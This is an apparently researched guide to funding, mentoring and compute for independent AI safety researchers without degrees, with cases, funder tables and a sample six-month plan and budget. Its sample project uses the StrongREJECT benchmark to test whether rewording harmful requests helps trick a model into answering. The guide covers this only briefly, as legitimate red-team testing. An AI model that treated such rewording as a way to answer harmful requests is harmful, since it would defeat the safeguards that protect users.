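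In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 early grants. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had fallen short, and there was too little information to judge the other six. People who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. This gives funders a reason to care about track records, although the evidence is thin. Sempere relied mostly on quick web searches, and some grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Some weren't researchers, including one who made videos about alignment and another who ran a community centre in Moscow.

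### Why someone might choose to work alone

Wentworth was 29 when he wrote the guide and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He set his own research agenda. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually got a decision in about a month. He acknowledged that he had received several grants from the fund and knew some of the people who made its decisions.

Wentworth's main argument is that alignment is an unsettled field. A newcomer to a settled field can learn the standard methods from a supervisor and then extend them, but nobody yet knows which methods are right for alignment, so they may spend years learning a mistaken approach there. An independent researcher can start from different assumptions and bring in tools that others in the field lack. Wentworth had drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

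This argument is strongest for theoretical research. Testing existing AI models requires methods that others have already worked out, and a beginner who doesn't know them may waste months.

The freedom also creates extra work, because researchers share so few assumptions that each has to explain why a problem matters, why their tools might help and what success would look like. Wentworth regards writing these explanations as a central part of the job. He thought newcomers' most common mistake was having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment were or how their work would help overcome them. He recommended starting with two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? In 2021 he guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer both got funded.

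The financial argument has weakened because the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and $90,000 looks modest beside the salaries METR was offering in 2026.

### A stopgap for missing organisations

Marius Hobbhahn, who wanted the field to create many more organisations, thought independent research was a temporary solution for a few people. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. He also thought women were less willing to take it than men, though he had only anecdotes to support this. He believed most people work better in a team and enjoy it more.

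One software engineer with two children wrote in 2023 that they found grants of six to 12 months far too insecure. If that is typical, it is a problem for Wentworth's plan to recruit somewhat older people with broad technical knowledge, who are the most likely to have children and a mortgage.

Another objection is that independent researchers lack supervision. Soon after FTX collapsed, a researcher at the safety non-profit FAR AI argued that people learn to do research mainly from others who are better at it, so newcomers who work alone are unlikely to become the senior researchers the field lacks. The researcher couldn't think of another field in which juniors worked without supervision, and also thought that working independently was bad for careers, because even a mediocre doctorate earns someone a title, whereas two years of failed independent projects leave them with very little.

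Even successful independent work may not help a researcher's career much outside the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety built its own system for training, funding and publishing, largely apart from academia. A university or an ordinary employer may not know how to judge a few well-regarded forum posts.

One person replied that Einstein did his most famous work outside a university. But by 1905 he had a university education in physics, several published papers and a steady job at the patent office, so he is a better example of what a trained person can do alone. Another replied that independent work suits unsettled fields better than settled ones, and that most research fails in universities too. A third pointed out that a grant for independent alignment research was easier to get than a place on many doctoral programmes. That is a good reason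 to apply for a grant, but it doesn't answer the point about learning. The same person guessed that the best juniors could lead a team after a year or two of independent research.

People who had tried independent research described problems a supervisor would have helped with. One researcher in London, after nine months building skills and a few months working independently, found it hard to know whether to persist with an idea or try another. A second wanted colleagues to share the routine programming and point out mistakes. AI agents can now write much of the routine code, but they are still poor at noticing when a result is meaningless.

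The two sides are partly talking about different people. Wentworth wrote for readers who had roughly graduate-level technical knowledge and wanted to set their own agenda, though his guide also mentions working under a mentor or joining an organisation. The researcher at FAR AI was worried about juniors who had finished a short training programme, couldn't find a job and turned to grants because nothing else was available.

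The case for funding those juniors to work independently depends on how many can do useful work alone. The imaginary field in the first section could spend its 30 spare salaries on seven extra supervised researchers, or pay 30 people to work independently. The independent grants would produce more research this year if more than about a quarter of the 30 did work as useful as a supervised researcher's, but the seven supervised researchers would be more likely to become supervisors later. Nobody seems to have measured what share of juniors can do such work alone. Sempere's results don't show it, because they mix research with other projects and cover only people the fund had chosen.

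### The legibility trap

People in AI safety call evidence "legible" when a stranger can check it. Funders want legible evidence of ability before they pay anyone, but producing it takes time that many applicants can't free up without funding.

A software engineer described this problem in a LessWrong post in May 2023. The engineer had a computer science degree and commercial experience, and had taken an introductory AI safety course, done some research and writing for a small non-profit, and contributed a piece of code to an open-source project for testing language models. But they had no alignment research to show. Their full-time job left them tired, and writing clearly about alignment was hard work. They had already spent an embarrassingly long time on side businesses, hoping to earn enough to fund themselves. They thought their best skills, such as learning quickly and coming up with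 ideas, didn't show on a CV.

They also worried that a good idea about alignment might help companies build more powerful systems, so publishing it to impress a funder could do harm. This worry is less common outside AI safety. One reader answered that research too dangerous to publish mostly isn't worth doing, but the engineer thought some work might be both dangerous and essential. Either way, an applicant who keeps their best ideas private has little to show a grantmaker who doesn't know them.

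How trapped someone is depends mainly on their savings. Another reader, who had about three years of savings, asked Wentworth how long to work on alignment before applying for a grant, and suggested eight weeks. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 was more realistic. The midpoint, 14 weeks, is 560 hours at 40 hours a week. Someone with living costs of $3,000 a month and a half-time job that covers half of them would need another $1,500 a month from savings.

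| How the applicant finds 560 hours | Time needed | Savings used |
|---|---|---|
| Full time, with no job | 14 weeks | $9,700 |
| 20 hours a week, beside a half-time job | 28 weeks | $9,700 |
| Eight hours a week, beside a full-time job | 70 weeks | None |

A month's wait for the decision adds up to $3,000. The applicant in the first section who won a place at Oxford had also relied on savings. Someone without savings can take the slow route, but 70 weeks is a long time in a field that changes quickly. Eight productive hours a week may also be too many for a person with a demanding job or small children.

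Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, although he spent part of that year trying other things. He guessed that someone with his background who already knew what they wanted to do would need only a few months to get a grant.

The physicist Steven Byrnes found funding for alignment research without first leaving his job. He took up alignment as a hobby in early 2019, hoping at first to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about better ones for roughly a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him and told him what was missing. He didn't have time to do most of what it suggested, but someone passed his application on, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. He had a full-time job and children throughout, and found the process exhausting.

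A funder can help people escape the trap by paying for the trial period. A guest manager told the software engineer that the Long-Term Future Fund often gave people grants of about six months to try alignment research, at 70% of what they could earn in industry, and could extend the support if they did well. The lower rate discouraged people who only wanted the money. Trial grants cost more than asking applicants to do the work first, and more of them will fail. But they reach people who can't afford to work unpaid, and a funder that requires a track record will rarely see those people.

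### Chris Olah and the EleutherAI volunteers

Chris Olah, who helped to found interpretability research and later co-founded Anthropic, has no degree. As he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), he left university to support an innocent man facing terrorism charges and didn't go back.

Olah did have several other advantages. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to work on their own projects. He thought the approval helped him even more than the money, because the adults around him stopped objecting to his plans. The writer and physicist Michael Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah also wrote clear, illustrated explanations of machine learning, gave talks about his research, and once spent a week writing an email to ask a professor to consider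 him for a doctorate. The professor accepted him, though he didn't go. After one of the talks, Google took him on as an intern in a research group of about 30 people, and he stayed an intern there for two years.

Olah lacked a degree but had money, a mentor and work that people could inspect. He also had good timing, since machine learning was then a small field growing quickly. When people write to ask whether they should go to university, he tells almost all of them to go. His test for skipping it is whether they can support themselves and have already finished a large project that nobody made them do. He also mentioned drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Most American work visas require a degree, and he had missed many of the friendships that people make at university.

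EleutherAI solved the same problems for a group. It began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They organised everything on a Discord chat server that anyone could join, and held nearly all their discussions in public. Companies and other donors gave them money and computing power. Within two years they had released a widely used collection of training text, a tool for testing models, and GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest English language model available to the public.

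An unknown volunteer there could build a track record and meet people with good reason to vouch for them, both of which are very hard to do alone. Every contribution was public, and other members could see how someone handled a problem over several weeks. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little computer science and no research experience were leading projects, or doing core work on them, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they were describing their own organisation.

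They also acknowledged problems. Nobody paid the volunteers, who often lost interest, finished work late or never finished it. Outsiders could take ideas from the public discussions and publish them first. The group accepted this risk in order to work in the open, but it is a serious one for a newcomer whose only asset is the credit for one good idea. People also still needed another source of income. Three of the paper's five authors also list a university affiliation.

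These stories come from a selected sample, because nobody interviews the people who tried the same thing and failed. Suppose 1,000 people without degrees write about AI in public, and ten of them get jobs at leading labs. All ten may say that the writing helped, and they may be right, but someone who hears only from them won't learn about the 990 who also wrote and weren't hired. Olah's advice is more credible than most success stories because he warns people against copying him. Sempere's review is also more useful than its small size suggests, because it started from a list of grants and included the failures, though it doesn't cover people who never got a grant.

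### Whether jobs and grants discourage ambitious work

Freedom to choose what to work on is useful only if somebody will pay for the results. In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote that he wished the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, but that both jobs and funding discouraged this. He wanted to thank people who had taken such risks and had little to show for them.

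Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies, which push people towards whatever matters to the company now. He disagreed about funding, and doubted that the field needed more encouragement of this kind. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but thought ambitious interpretability research had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He thought LessWrong readers were already too easily impressed by bold new ideas.

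Braun answered that a proposal with no short-term milestones is very hard to evaluate, and named several kinds of ambitious work he valued, including Byrnes's. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes had funding. Braun accepted this but thought that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company doing less ambitious safety work. Braun later added that he thought most research fields shared the problem, and that he hadn't meant grantmakers could easily fix it.

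Shlegeris and Braun were partly arguing about different standards. Byrnes's case supports Shlegeris on whether ambitious researchers can get grants, and Braun on whether they give up a lot of money by not taking a job. Shlegeris also has some stake in the matter, since Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said the foundation had made around $40 million of grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people who knew the LessWrong literature well and wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. The grantmaker had counted only the grants that came quickly to mind, and said the foundation wanted to spend more. The sum is large for this kind of work, but it is less than 4% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on course to commit in 2026, although the two periods don't match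 exactly. The grantmaker also didn't say how much went to individuals, and a theorist working alone has very different odds of getting funded from one at a funded organisation.

An unknown applicant with an ambitious idea is probably the hardest to judge. One participant, who had spent years around grantmaking but had not taken part in decisions on this kind of project, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that many of them had strong opinions and research they would rather be doing. Another participant thought it reasonable to hold ambitious work to a higher standard, since it is harder to do well and the least experienced people are often the most eager to try it.

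Several people questioned whether newcomers should be ambitious. The typical AI safety researcher is probably new to the field and may be new to research. Researchers find out much sooner whether an idea was wrong if the project is narrow, which matters even more for someone working alone, with no supervisor to tell them. Wentworth's guide gives nearly the opposite advice, but to people with more training. A beginner could reasonably finish one or two small projects before trying something more ambitious. Those projects would also give funders something to inspect.

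Funders could make better use of the evaluators they have. Braun said that leading interpretability researchers receive far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, and expected the same in other parts of the field.

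## Where independent researchers get money, mentors and compute

In early December 2026, independent researchers could still apply to several funders, but most of the autumn deadlines for fellowships, residencies and office space had passed. Many who start soon will therefore have to look for a grant before they have a mentor, even though a mentor's reference would make a grant easier to get.

### Funders that accept individuals

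EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund is the nearest replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August. It accepts applications all year from individuals and organisations starting something new. Grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. They can pay for technical research, policy analysis, forecasting or a researcher's own training.

It is hard to predict how much this fund can pay out, or how fast. Its initial sum of about $1 million would cover only six grants at the top of the usual range, or 100 at the bottom. EA Funds didn't promise a response time and warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. The first quarterly report, due by the end of 2026, should show how long applicants have waited.

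Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is a better match for someone changing careers. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore, and people in any country can apply. Its examples include a software engineer who spends three months studying for information-security certificates and a physicist with a new doctorate who spends six months learning machine learning and trying interpretability projects. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed the programme as open in mid-November.

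The application consists mainly of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV, and academic transcripts if the applicant has any. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks. It wants evidence that applicants have thought critically about how their plan could lead to useful work, even if the plan may fail.

The programme doesn't require a degree, but its published success stories don't show how often people without one get funded. All four featured recipients studied at university. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, and the grant then paid for a master's degree in machine learning. She now works at UK AISI. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, used a grant to look for a way into AI safety. He took an internship instead of following his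 original plan, and it became a job. Cai estimates that without the grant he would have made the move several months later, so the grant had a useful effect, but a much smaller one than bringing in someone who would never have come.

Coefficient Giving may also turn down good applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees have to report other income, and the foundation may then change the size or length of the grant. Applicants who plan to keep a part-time job should therefore include it in the budget.

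Coefficient Giving's open programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, accepts individuals and part-time projects, but it mainly supports training, events, mentoring and writing that help other people enter the field. This makes it a poor fit for someone who wants to run experiments.

Individuals can also use Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, which reaches many donors with one form. Applicants explain what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, then add logistical details. They can keep editing the application after they submit it. Funders, evaluators and people with their own grant budgets can read it, and may show it to outsiders for advice. Applicants who worry that an idea could be dangerous should leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them about it.

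An application sent in December will probably wait more than four months for a decision. *Lightcone Commons* sets each deadline two months before the quarterly recommendations. The next recommendations are due around 22 January 2027, so their deadline should have fallen around 22 November. December's applicants would be considered in the following round, hear around 22 April and receive money up to a month later. Some may hear sooner from a direct grantor, who can spend a budget from a funder without waiting for the round. Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money this way within one or two weeks, but in July this was still a goal for future rounds.

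Smaller sums may be available through Manifund, a website where people publicly post funding proposals. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says historically anyone could apply. Much of the money comes from regrantors, people who know the field and have a budget to give away as they choose. In 2025 Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The first ten included Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda.

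*Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know subjects and people that the professional doesn't. This is plausible, and regranting would help applicants whom large funders have never met. But a regrantor still has to notice the proposal. When the safety researcher Evan Hubinger funded the first proposal from Timaeus, a research group, two other regrantors added money because of his support. Applicants may wait indefinitely for funding if they have no respected supporter to attract others.

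Funding requests on Manifund can be very small. Neuronpedia, a tool for looking inside language models, began with a request for $2,500 and was later used by researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neuronpedia is an unusually successful example, chosen by an organisation that was raising money for regranting.

Manifund also distributed the money for a $1 million round in the summer. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* offered individuals $5,000 to $50,000, including for career changes "justified by prior accomplishments", and didn't require a legal entity. The main deadline was 13 July, and later applicants could get money only while some remained. *Find funding fast*, which advertised the round, notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide and others days.

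The UK-led Alignment Project is much less useful to a person working alone. Its grants are usually £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and may come with computing power and expert advice. In that title, "independent" means independent of the leading AI companies. fundsforNGOs, a grants directory, says applicants in the 2025 round had to represent a registered legal entity. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* refers to "individuals affiliated with eligible organisations", so someone with a university or non-profit willing to host them may have been able to apply.

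AISI's *The Alignment Project* is closed to new applications. The institute says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but it expects to offer other academic grants. An unaffiliated researcher interested in one of those would benefit from looking for a host now. For some of its funding, AISI first asks for an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, so applicants can learn whether they qualify before writing a full proposal.

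### Programmes that provide a mentor

Part-time programmes are the least risky way to find a mentor, since participants can usually keep their jobs. SPAR, which Kairos runs, matches people with mentors for remote research projects of about three months. AI Safety Camp forms online teams around projects proposed by the team leaders. Larkin listed the camp's application window for team members as 13 to 29 November in the November update of her directory, so newcomers in December have missed it. They can still apply by 16 December for the February round of a fellowship run by Iliad, the group behind the theory conference.

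The full-time programmes offer more support, but applicants wait longer to start. The winter 2027 MATS fellowship pays $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, nearly $18,000 in total, and covers housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power. MATS welcomes technical people without machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. Applications closed on 6 September, more than four months before the fellowship starts.

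Larkin reports a different stipend for the same cohort, $1,250 a week, or about $5,400 a month. Directories are useful for finding programmes, but applicants should get amounts and dates from the programme itself.

Most of the next openings are for the summer. LASR Labs, in London, pays £15,000 for 13 weeks of research in small teams. Its next cohort is due to run from June to September 2027. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months and doesn't require experience in AI safety. ARENA, a London course of four or five weeks, teaches engineers the technical skills that research fellowships expect, and covers travel and accommodation. Its teaching materials are free online. All three programs had forms for registering interest in future cohorts.

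### The MATS Residency

A few experienced researchers can now work independently on a salary. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year, each for six to 24 months, and pay them $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents choose their own research and receive benefits, advice and computing power with no preset limit. They must spend at least a third of the residency in one of MATS's offices in London, Berkeley or Washington. Salaries for 30 residents would total between $4.7 million and $8.6 million a year.

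MATS says it judges the quality of applicants' work, "not the titles on your CV". People without a degree can therefore apply, but beginners have little chance. In its launch announcement, MATS asked for a substantial body of serious work, which could be confidential, unpublished or done outside a traditional research job.

Applicants choose one of three tracks, which MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes in detail.

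MATS's Bridge track is for experienced people, such as professors, security specialists or researchers who have been making AI more capable, who want to bring their expertise into AI safety. It lasts six to 24 months. Newcomers begin with an orientation week and a short project that applies their expertise to a safety problem, and MATS helps them look for a job afterwards. MATS advises people without a visible record in AI safety to consider Bridge or a fellowship, but Bridge applicants still need research experience from elsewhere.

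Anchor is for people who already know AI safety well and have a research programme that doesn't obviously fit at an existing organisation. They stay for one to two years, with a major review after 12 months. Anchor might suit a theorist who has been funded by grants for several years and doesn't want to manage a team or start a doctorate. Applicants can show their ability through writing and other work outside academic papers.

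Incubation is for starting a new line of research, and perhaps an organisation to pursue it. Individuals and teams can apply, but at least one member must have shown research ability. Once admitted, they submit a plan for the first 90 days, including the results that would make them stop or change direction. They must also explain who will oversee the work and how they will handle findings that could be misused.

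The residency would solve several problems with independent research. Its salary and length make it more realistic for people with children or a mortgage, and its advisers meet residents after each block of about 12 weeks. But it has only 30 places, and MATS tells people who mainly lack money or compute to consider a grant instead. The first application window closed on 31 October, and the next opens in March 2027.

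### Compute and a place to work

Researchers who need to train models can apply for credits from Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases the weights of some models for anyone to download and modify. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. The suggested research questions include whether safety training survives later fine-tuning for another purpose, and whether a developer can make a model better at defending computers without improving its ability to attack them by as much.

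These topics suit a capable engineer because many of the experiments have clear measurements. Thinking Machines also says that negative results can help show the limits of a safeguard. The company has an interest in making open models safer because it publishes them, but the questions also matter to people with no stake in its products. The credits don't cover living costs and are useful only for research that needs fine-tuning. Someone testing models as they are may need a few hundred dollars of ordinary cloud computing, which can go in a grant budget.

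The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given researchers free use of its cluster of AI chips. The cluster has mostly served university groups, so an unaffiliated researcher should ask whether they are eligible before designing a project around it.

Foresight Institute provides money, offices and compute. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme accepted individuals and offered grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, with workspace in San Francisco or Berlin. Foresight strongly preferred people who would work there in person and considered applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. It also wanted AI to do most of the work in each project, which rules out much theoretical research. The deadline was 31 October, and decisions take about three months. Foresight also set up a community hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI, one of the few such places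 outside Europe and the United States.

Other workplaces include the London Initiative for Safe AI, FAR.Labs in Berkeley and the visiting fellowship at Constellation. For people who work best around other researchers, MATS names all three as alternatives to its Anchor track. A beginner may gain more from paying for a desk near people who will look at a confusing result than from spending the same money on compute.

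The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Source | What it gives | Who can apply | What applicants need to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Individuals and organisations | A new project that helps make advanced AI go well | Open all year |
| Coefficient Giving, career transitions | Study, living costs, time to explore | Individuals in any country | A short plan, a budget and a CV | Open; aims to answer in six weeks |
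| Lightcone Commons | No fixed amount | Individuals and organisations, with payment problems in Russia and India | The work, the use of the money and the people involved | Open; quarterly decisions |
| Manifund | Regrants usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Historically anyone | A proposal that persuades a regrantor or donor | Depends on regrantors' budgets |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | People with an eligible organisation | A research proposal | Closed |
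| MATS fellowship | $6,400 a month, housing, compute, mentor | Individuals | Reasoning and research potential | Winter round closed |
| MATS Residency | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, compute, office | Experienced researchers | A serious body of work | Reopens in March 2027 |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits | People doing safety research on open-weight models | A project that needs fine-tuning | Launched in August |
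| Foresight Institute | Usually $30,000 to $100,000, office, compute | Individuals and organisations | An AI-driven project, preferably in person | Closed on 31 October |

### Fiscal sponsors, tax and visas

Some donors can give only to charitable work, and an individual isn't a charity. A fiscal sponsor solves this by receiving the donation, checking that the project is charitable, and paying the researcher. The researcher doesn't have to set up an organisation, but the sponsor will usually want to know how they spend the money.

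Lightcone Commons provides a fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work qualifies. Others can still receive money from funders who aren't limited to charitable grants. The platform's fees are added on top of each grant, so a person awarded $20,000 receives the full amount. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a similar arrangement for the organisation's earlier scheme, with Hack Club Bank as the sponsor. Granted AI, another grants directory, lists the AI Alignment Foundation as a sponsor for independent researchers, but applicants should confirm the terms with the foundation.

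Sponsorship doesn't make it possible to send money to every country. Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. Coefficient Giving's career grants are open to people in any country, but applicants in either of those two should ask how they would be paid before relying on a grant.

Tax depends on the country and on how the funder classifies the grant. A researcher who receives a grant in December and pays for a conference in January may owe tax on the whole grant in the first year and deduct the trip only in the second. In some countries, a private person can't deduct such costs. It can help if the funder pays for compute directly or gives the researcher a prepaid card for it. An hour with an accountant before signing the grant agreement costs little compared with an unexpected tax bill.

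The simplest plan for a first grant is to work where one already lives, because a grant doesn't give anyone permission to move abroad. The MATS Residency offers visa support and up to $25,000 for relocation, including costs for a partner and children. Larkin reports that the MATS fellowship can sponsor a J-1, a US exchange visa, and that ERA and ARENA cover visa costs. Covering these costs is different from sponsoring a visa. A person without a degree should ask which visa they would qualify for before giving up a home or a job.

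### Applications near the borderline

The Long-Term Future Fund once published nine fictionalised examples of applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The examples are now historical, but they show how strong an application could be and still be borderline. These are the five closest to AI research by individuals or small teams.

| Proposed work | Request | Cost per person per month | What the applicants had already done |
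|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of independent research on deception by language models | $60,000 | $10,000 | Papers at major machine-learning venues; ran a large volunteering programme |
| A test of goal-directed behaviour, by three people over three months | $65,000 | $7,200 | Peer-reviewed papers; more than 25,000 test cases for public benchmarks |
| Three years of doctoral work on making AI more predictable | $175,000 | $4,900 | Journal papers and safety tests of language models |
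| Eight months studying alliances in AI governance | $40,000 | $5,000 | More than 50 long interviews; led technical research teams |
| Replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, at weekends | $6,000 | Part-time | Papers at major venues and open-source tools |

The Long-Term Future Fund didn't say which of the example applications it had funded, so readers can't tell what distinguished the funded ones from the rejected ones. The examples do show that publications and a credible plan weren't enough to make the decision easy. An applicant rejected at this level may still have met a basic standard.

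Whether applicants were accepted depended partly on the fund's budget. The fund told donors that more money would let it support projects of similar or slightly lower quality than those it already funded. If donations had risen, some rejected applicants would have got grants with the same applications.

Cost mattered too, because the fund wanted the most benefit for its money. The researcher asking for $60,000 had to promise about ten times as much value as the one asking for $6,000. The weekend researcher had kept a full-time job, so the fund could test the idea without covering all of their living costs. The same reader asked whether applicants near the borderline could have succeeded by asking for 10% to 25% less. Applicants could usefully ask themselves the same question, and could offer a funder two versions of the project, with the smaller one still producing a usable result.

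The five examples also fit the other evidence on what the fund valued, since no applicant relied on enthusiasm or private study alone. The governance applicant had the least conventional research record, but respected policy researchers had agreed to act as mentors. The fund changed details to protect applicants' identities, so the exact numbers matter less than the general pattern.

### A six-month plan for an engineer without a degree

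Suppose a software engineer has six years' experience but no degree, and nobody in AI safety knows their work. They spend $3,000 a month, have $9,000 in savings and can spare eight hours a week outside their job. They don't plan to move. Their six months run from 4 January to 4 July 2027, and they keep their job for at least the first 14 weeks.

The first project has to fit into about 48 hours. The engineer could use StrongREJECT, a public test Souly helped write that measures whether people can trick a model into answering harmful requests. They would write down what they expected to find, then run the test ten times on the same small open-weight model, letting its answers vary randomly as usual, and ten more times with the requests reworded.

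If the identical runs scored between 30% and 36%, an average of 34% after rewording would be no evidence that wording matters, while an average of 50% would suggest that the test depends heavily on its wording. Either result would be useful to people who rely on the test. The project uses skills the engineer already has and costs perhaps $200 in computing. It also requires checking how much a result varies by chance, which AI agents often don't do.

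The engineer needs two referees. A former manager can describe how they work, whether they finish things and how they react to mistakes. The other should be someone in AI safety who has read the project. On 1 February, with two weeks left, the engineer sends the draft and code to the people who designed the test and to three others who have used it, with one specific question for each. If someone replies in detail, the engineer fixes the problems they found, shows them the result, and then asks whether they would talk to a funder. A referee who has seen the engineer correct an error can tell the funder much more than one who only liked the final post.

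| Date in 2027 | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Starts the first project; asks the employer about 12 weeks of unpaid leave from April |
| 1 February | Sends a draft to five or so researchers |
| 15 February | Publishes the project; applies to Coefficient Giving and EA Funds; posts a proposal on Manifund |
| By 22 February | Applies to Lightcone Commons for the April decisions |
| 29 March | Should have Coefficient Giving's answer, if it takes six weeks |
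| 12 April | Begins 12 weeks of full-time work if a funder has agreed to pay; otherwise stays in the job |
| 22 April | Should have an answer from Lightcone Commons |
| 24 May | Decides whether to continue with the second project or change the question |
| 4 July | Stops, unless there is a job, a mentor or more money to continue with |

Coefficient Giving comes first because its programme is meant for career changes and it aims to answer before the proposed leave. EA Funds gives no firm date, so the engineer has no reason to delay that application. They can reuse most of the text for Lightcone Commons, then edit it in March if the other funders send comments. They should tell each funder about the other applications so that no two pay for the same weeks. They should also apply to summer fellowships and to the next round of SPAR when it opens, since a good mentor would justify changing the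 whole plan.

The budget covers only the 12 weeks of full-time work. The engineer rounds this up to three months' living costs and assumes a tax rate of 20%.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs, three months at $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Computing power | $1,500 |
| A desk in a shared office, three months at $300 | $900 |
| One conference or visit to a research group | $1,500 |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | $1,100 |
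| Tax | $3,500 |
| **Total** | **$17,500** |

The first five items come to $14,000. If the engineer has to pay 20% tax on the entire grant, they need $14,000 ÷ 0.8 = $17,500. If they can deduct the computing, desk and travel, they need to divide only the remaining $10,100 by 0.8, and the total falls to about $16,500. Someone who forgot tax and asked for $14,000 could be $2,800 short, almost a month's living costs.

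This engineer's 48 hours are far less than the 12 to 16 weeks Wentworth suggested, but that advice was for people setting their own research agenda. The engineer is asking for less money, to test whether they are suited to research, and has one finished project to support the request. The project may still not be enough, and nobody has published the success rate for applicants in this position.

The second project should build on the first and on what the referee found interesting. For example, the engineer could check whether several other safety tests are equally sensitive to wording. On 24 May, halfway through the full-time work, the engineer asks the referee and one other researcher whether the results so far would change anything in their own work. If both say no, the engineer moves to a different question, even if the code is going well.

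If every funder says no by 22 April, the engineer still has their job and savings. They can use any feedback to improve the application, do another small project in the evenings, or look for a part-time programme. If they get funding but haven't found further support by 4 July, they return to work with a published project or two. If they had to resign because their employer refused leave, the $9,000 in savings gives them three months to find another job.

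### Where such plans go wrong

Leaving a job before getting any feedback is probably the most expensive mistake. Suppose the same engineer resigned on 4 January, applied on the same dates, and received money from Lightcone Commons on 22 May. They would have needed about $13,600 to live on until then, and their savings would have run out in early April. They would also have resigned before learning whether anyone thought the work was good. If the employer refuses unpaid leave, the engineer should wait for a signed grant agreement before giving notice, even if that delays the start by a month.

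Other people never publish anything because their first project is too large. An engineer who spends six months on a general theory of deception may have nothing to show a funder, whereas checking an existing test can produce a result in six weeks. The engineer can return to the larger question afterwards, and by then someone may be willing to debate it with them.

A funder will learn more from a little-known referee who has read the applicant's code and can describe a weakness in it than from a famous researcher who barely knows the applicant. Choosing the famous researcher is a common mistake. Asking a referee early gives them time to refuse, which is better than a lukewarm reference the applicant never sees.

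Applicants also waste effort applying for funding they aren't eligible for. They propose direct research to a field-building programme, approach the Alignment Project without a host, or apply for a residency before they have done any research. Reading the list of eligible applicants first takes five minutes and can save several days of writing a proposal.

A researcher working on a grant may also have nobody to catch their mistakes. To guard against this, the engineer can arrange a weekly call with another researcher before the full-time work begins, and use it to go over the result they trust least.
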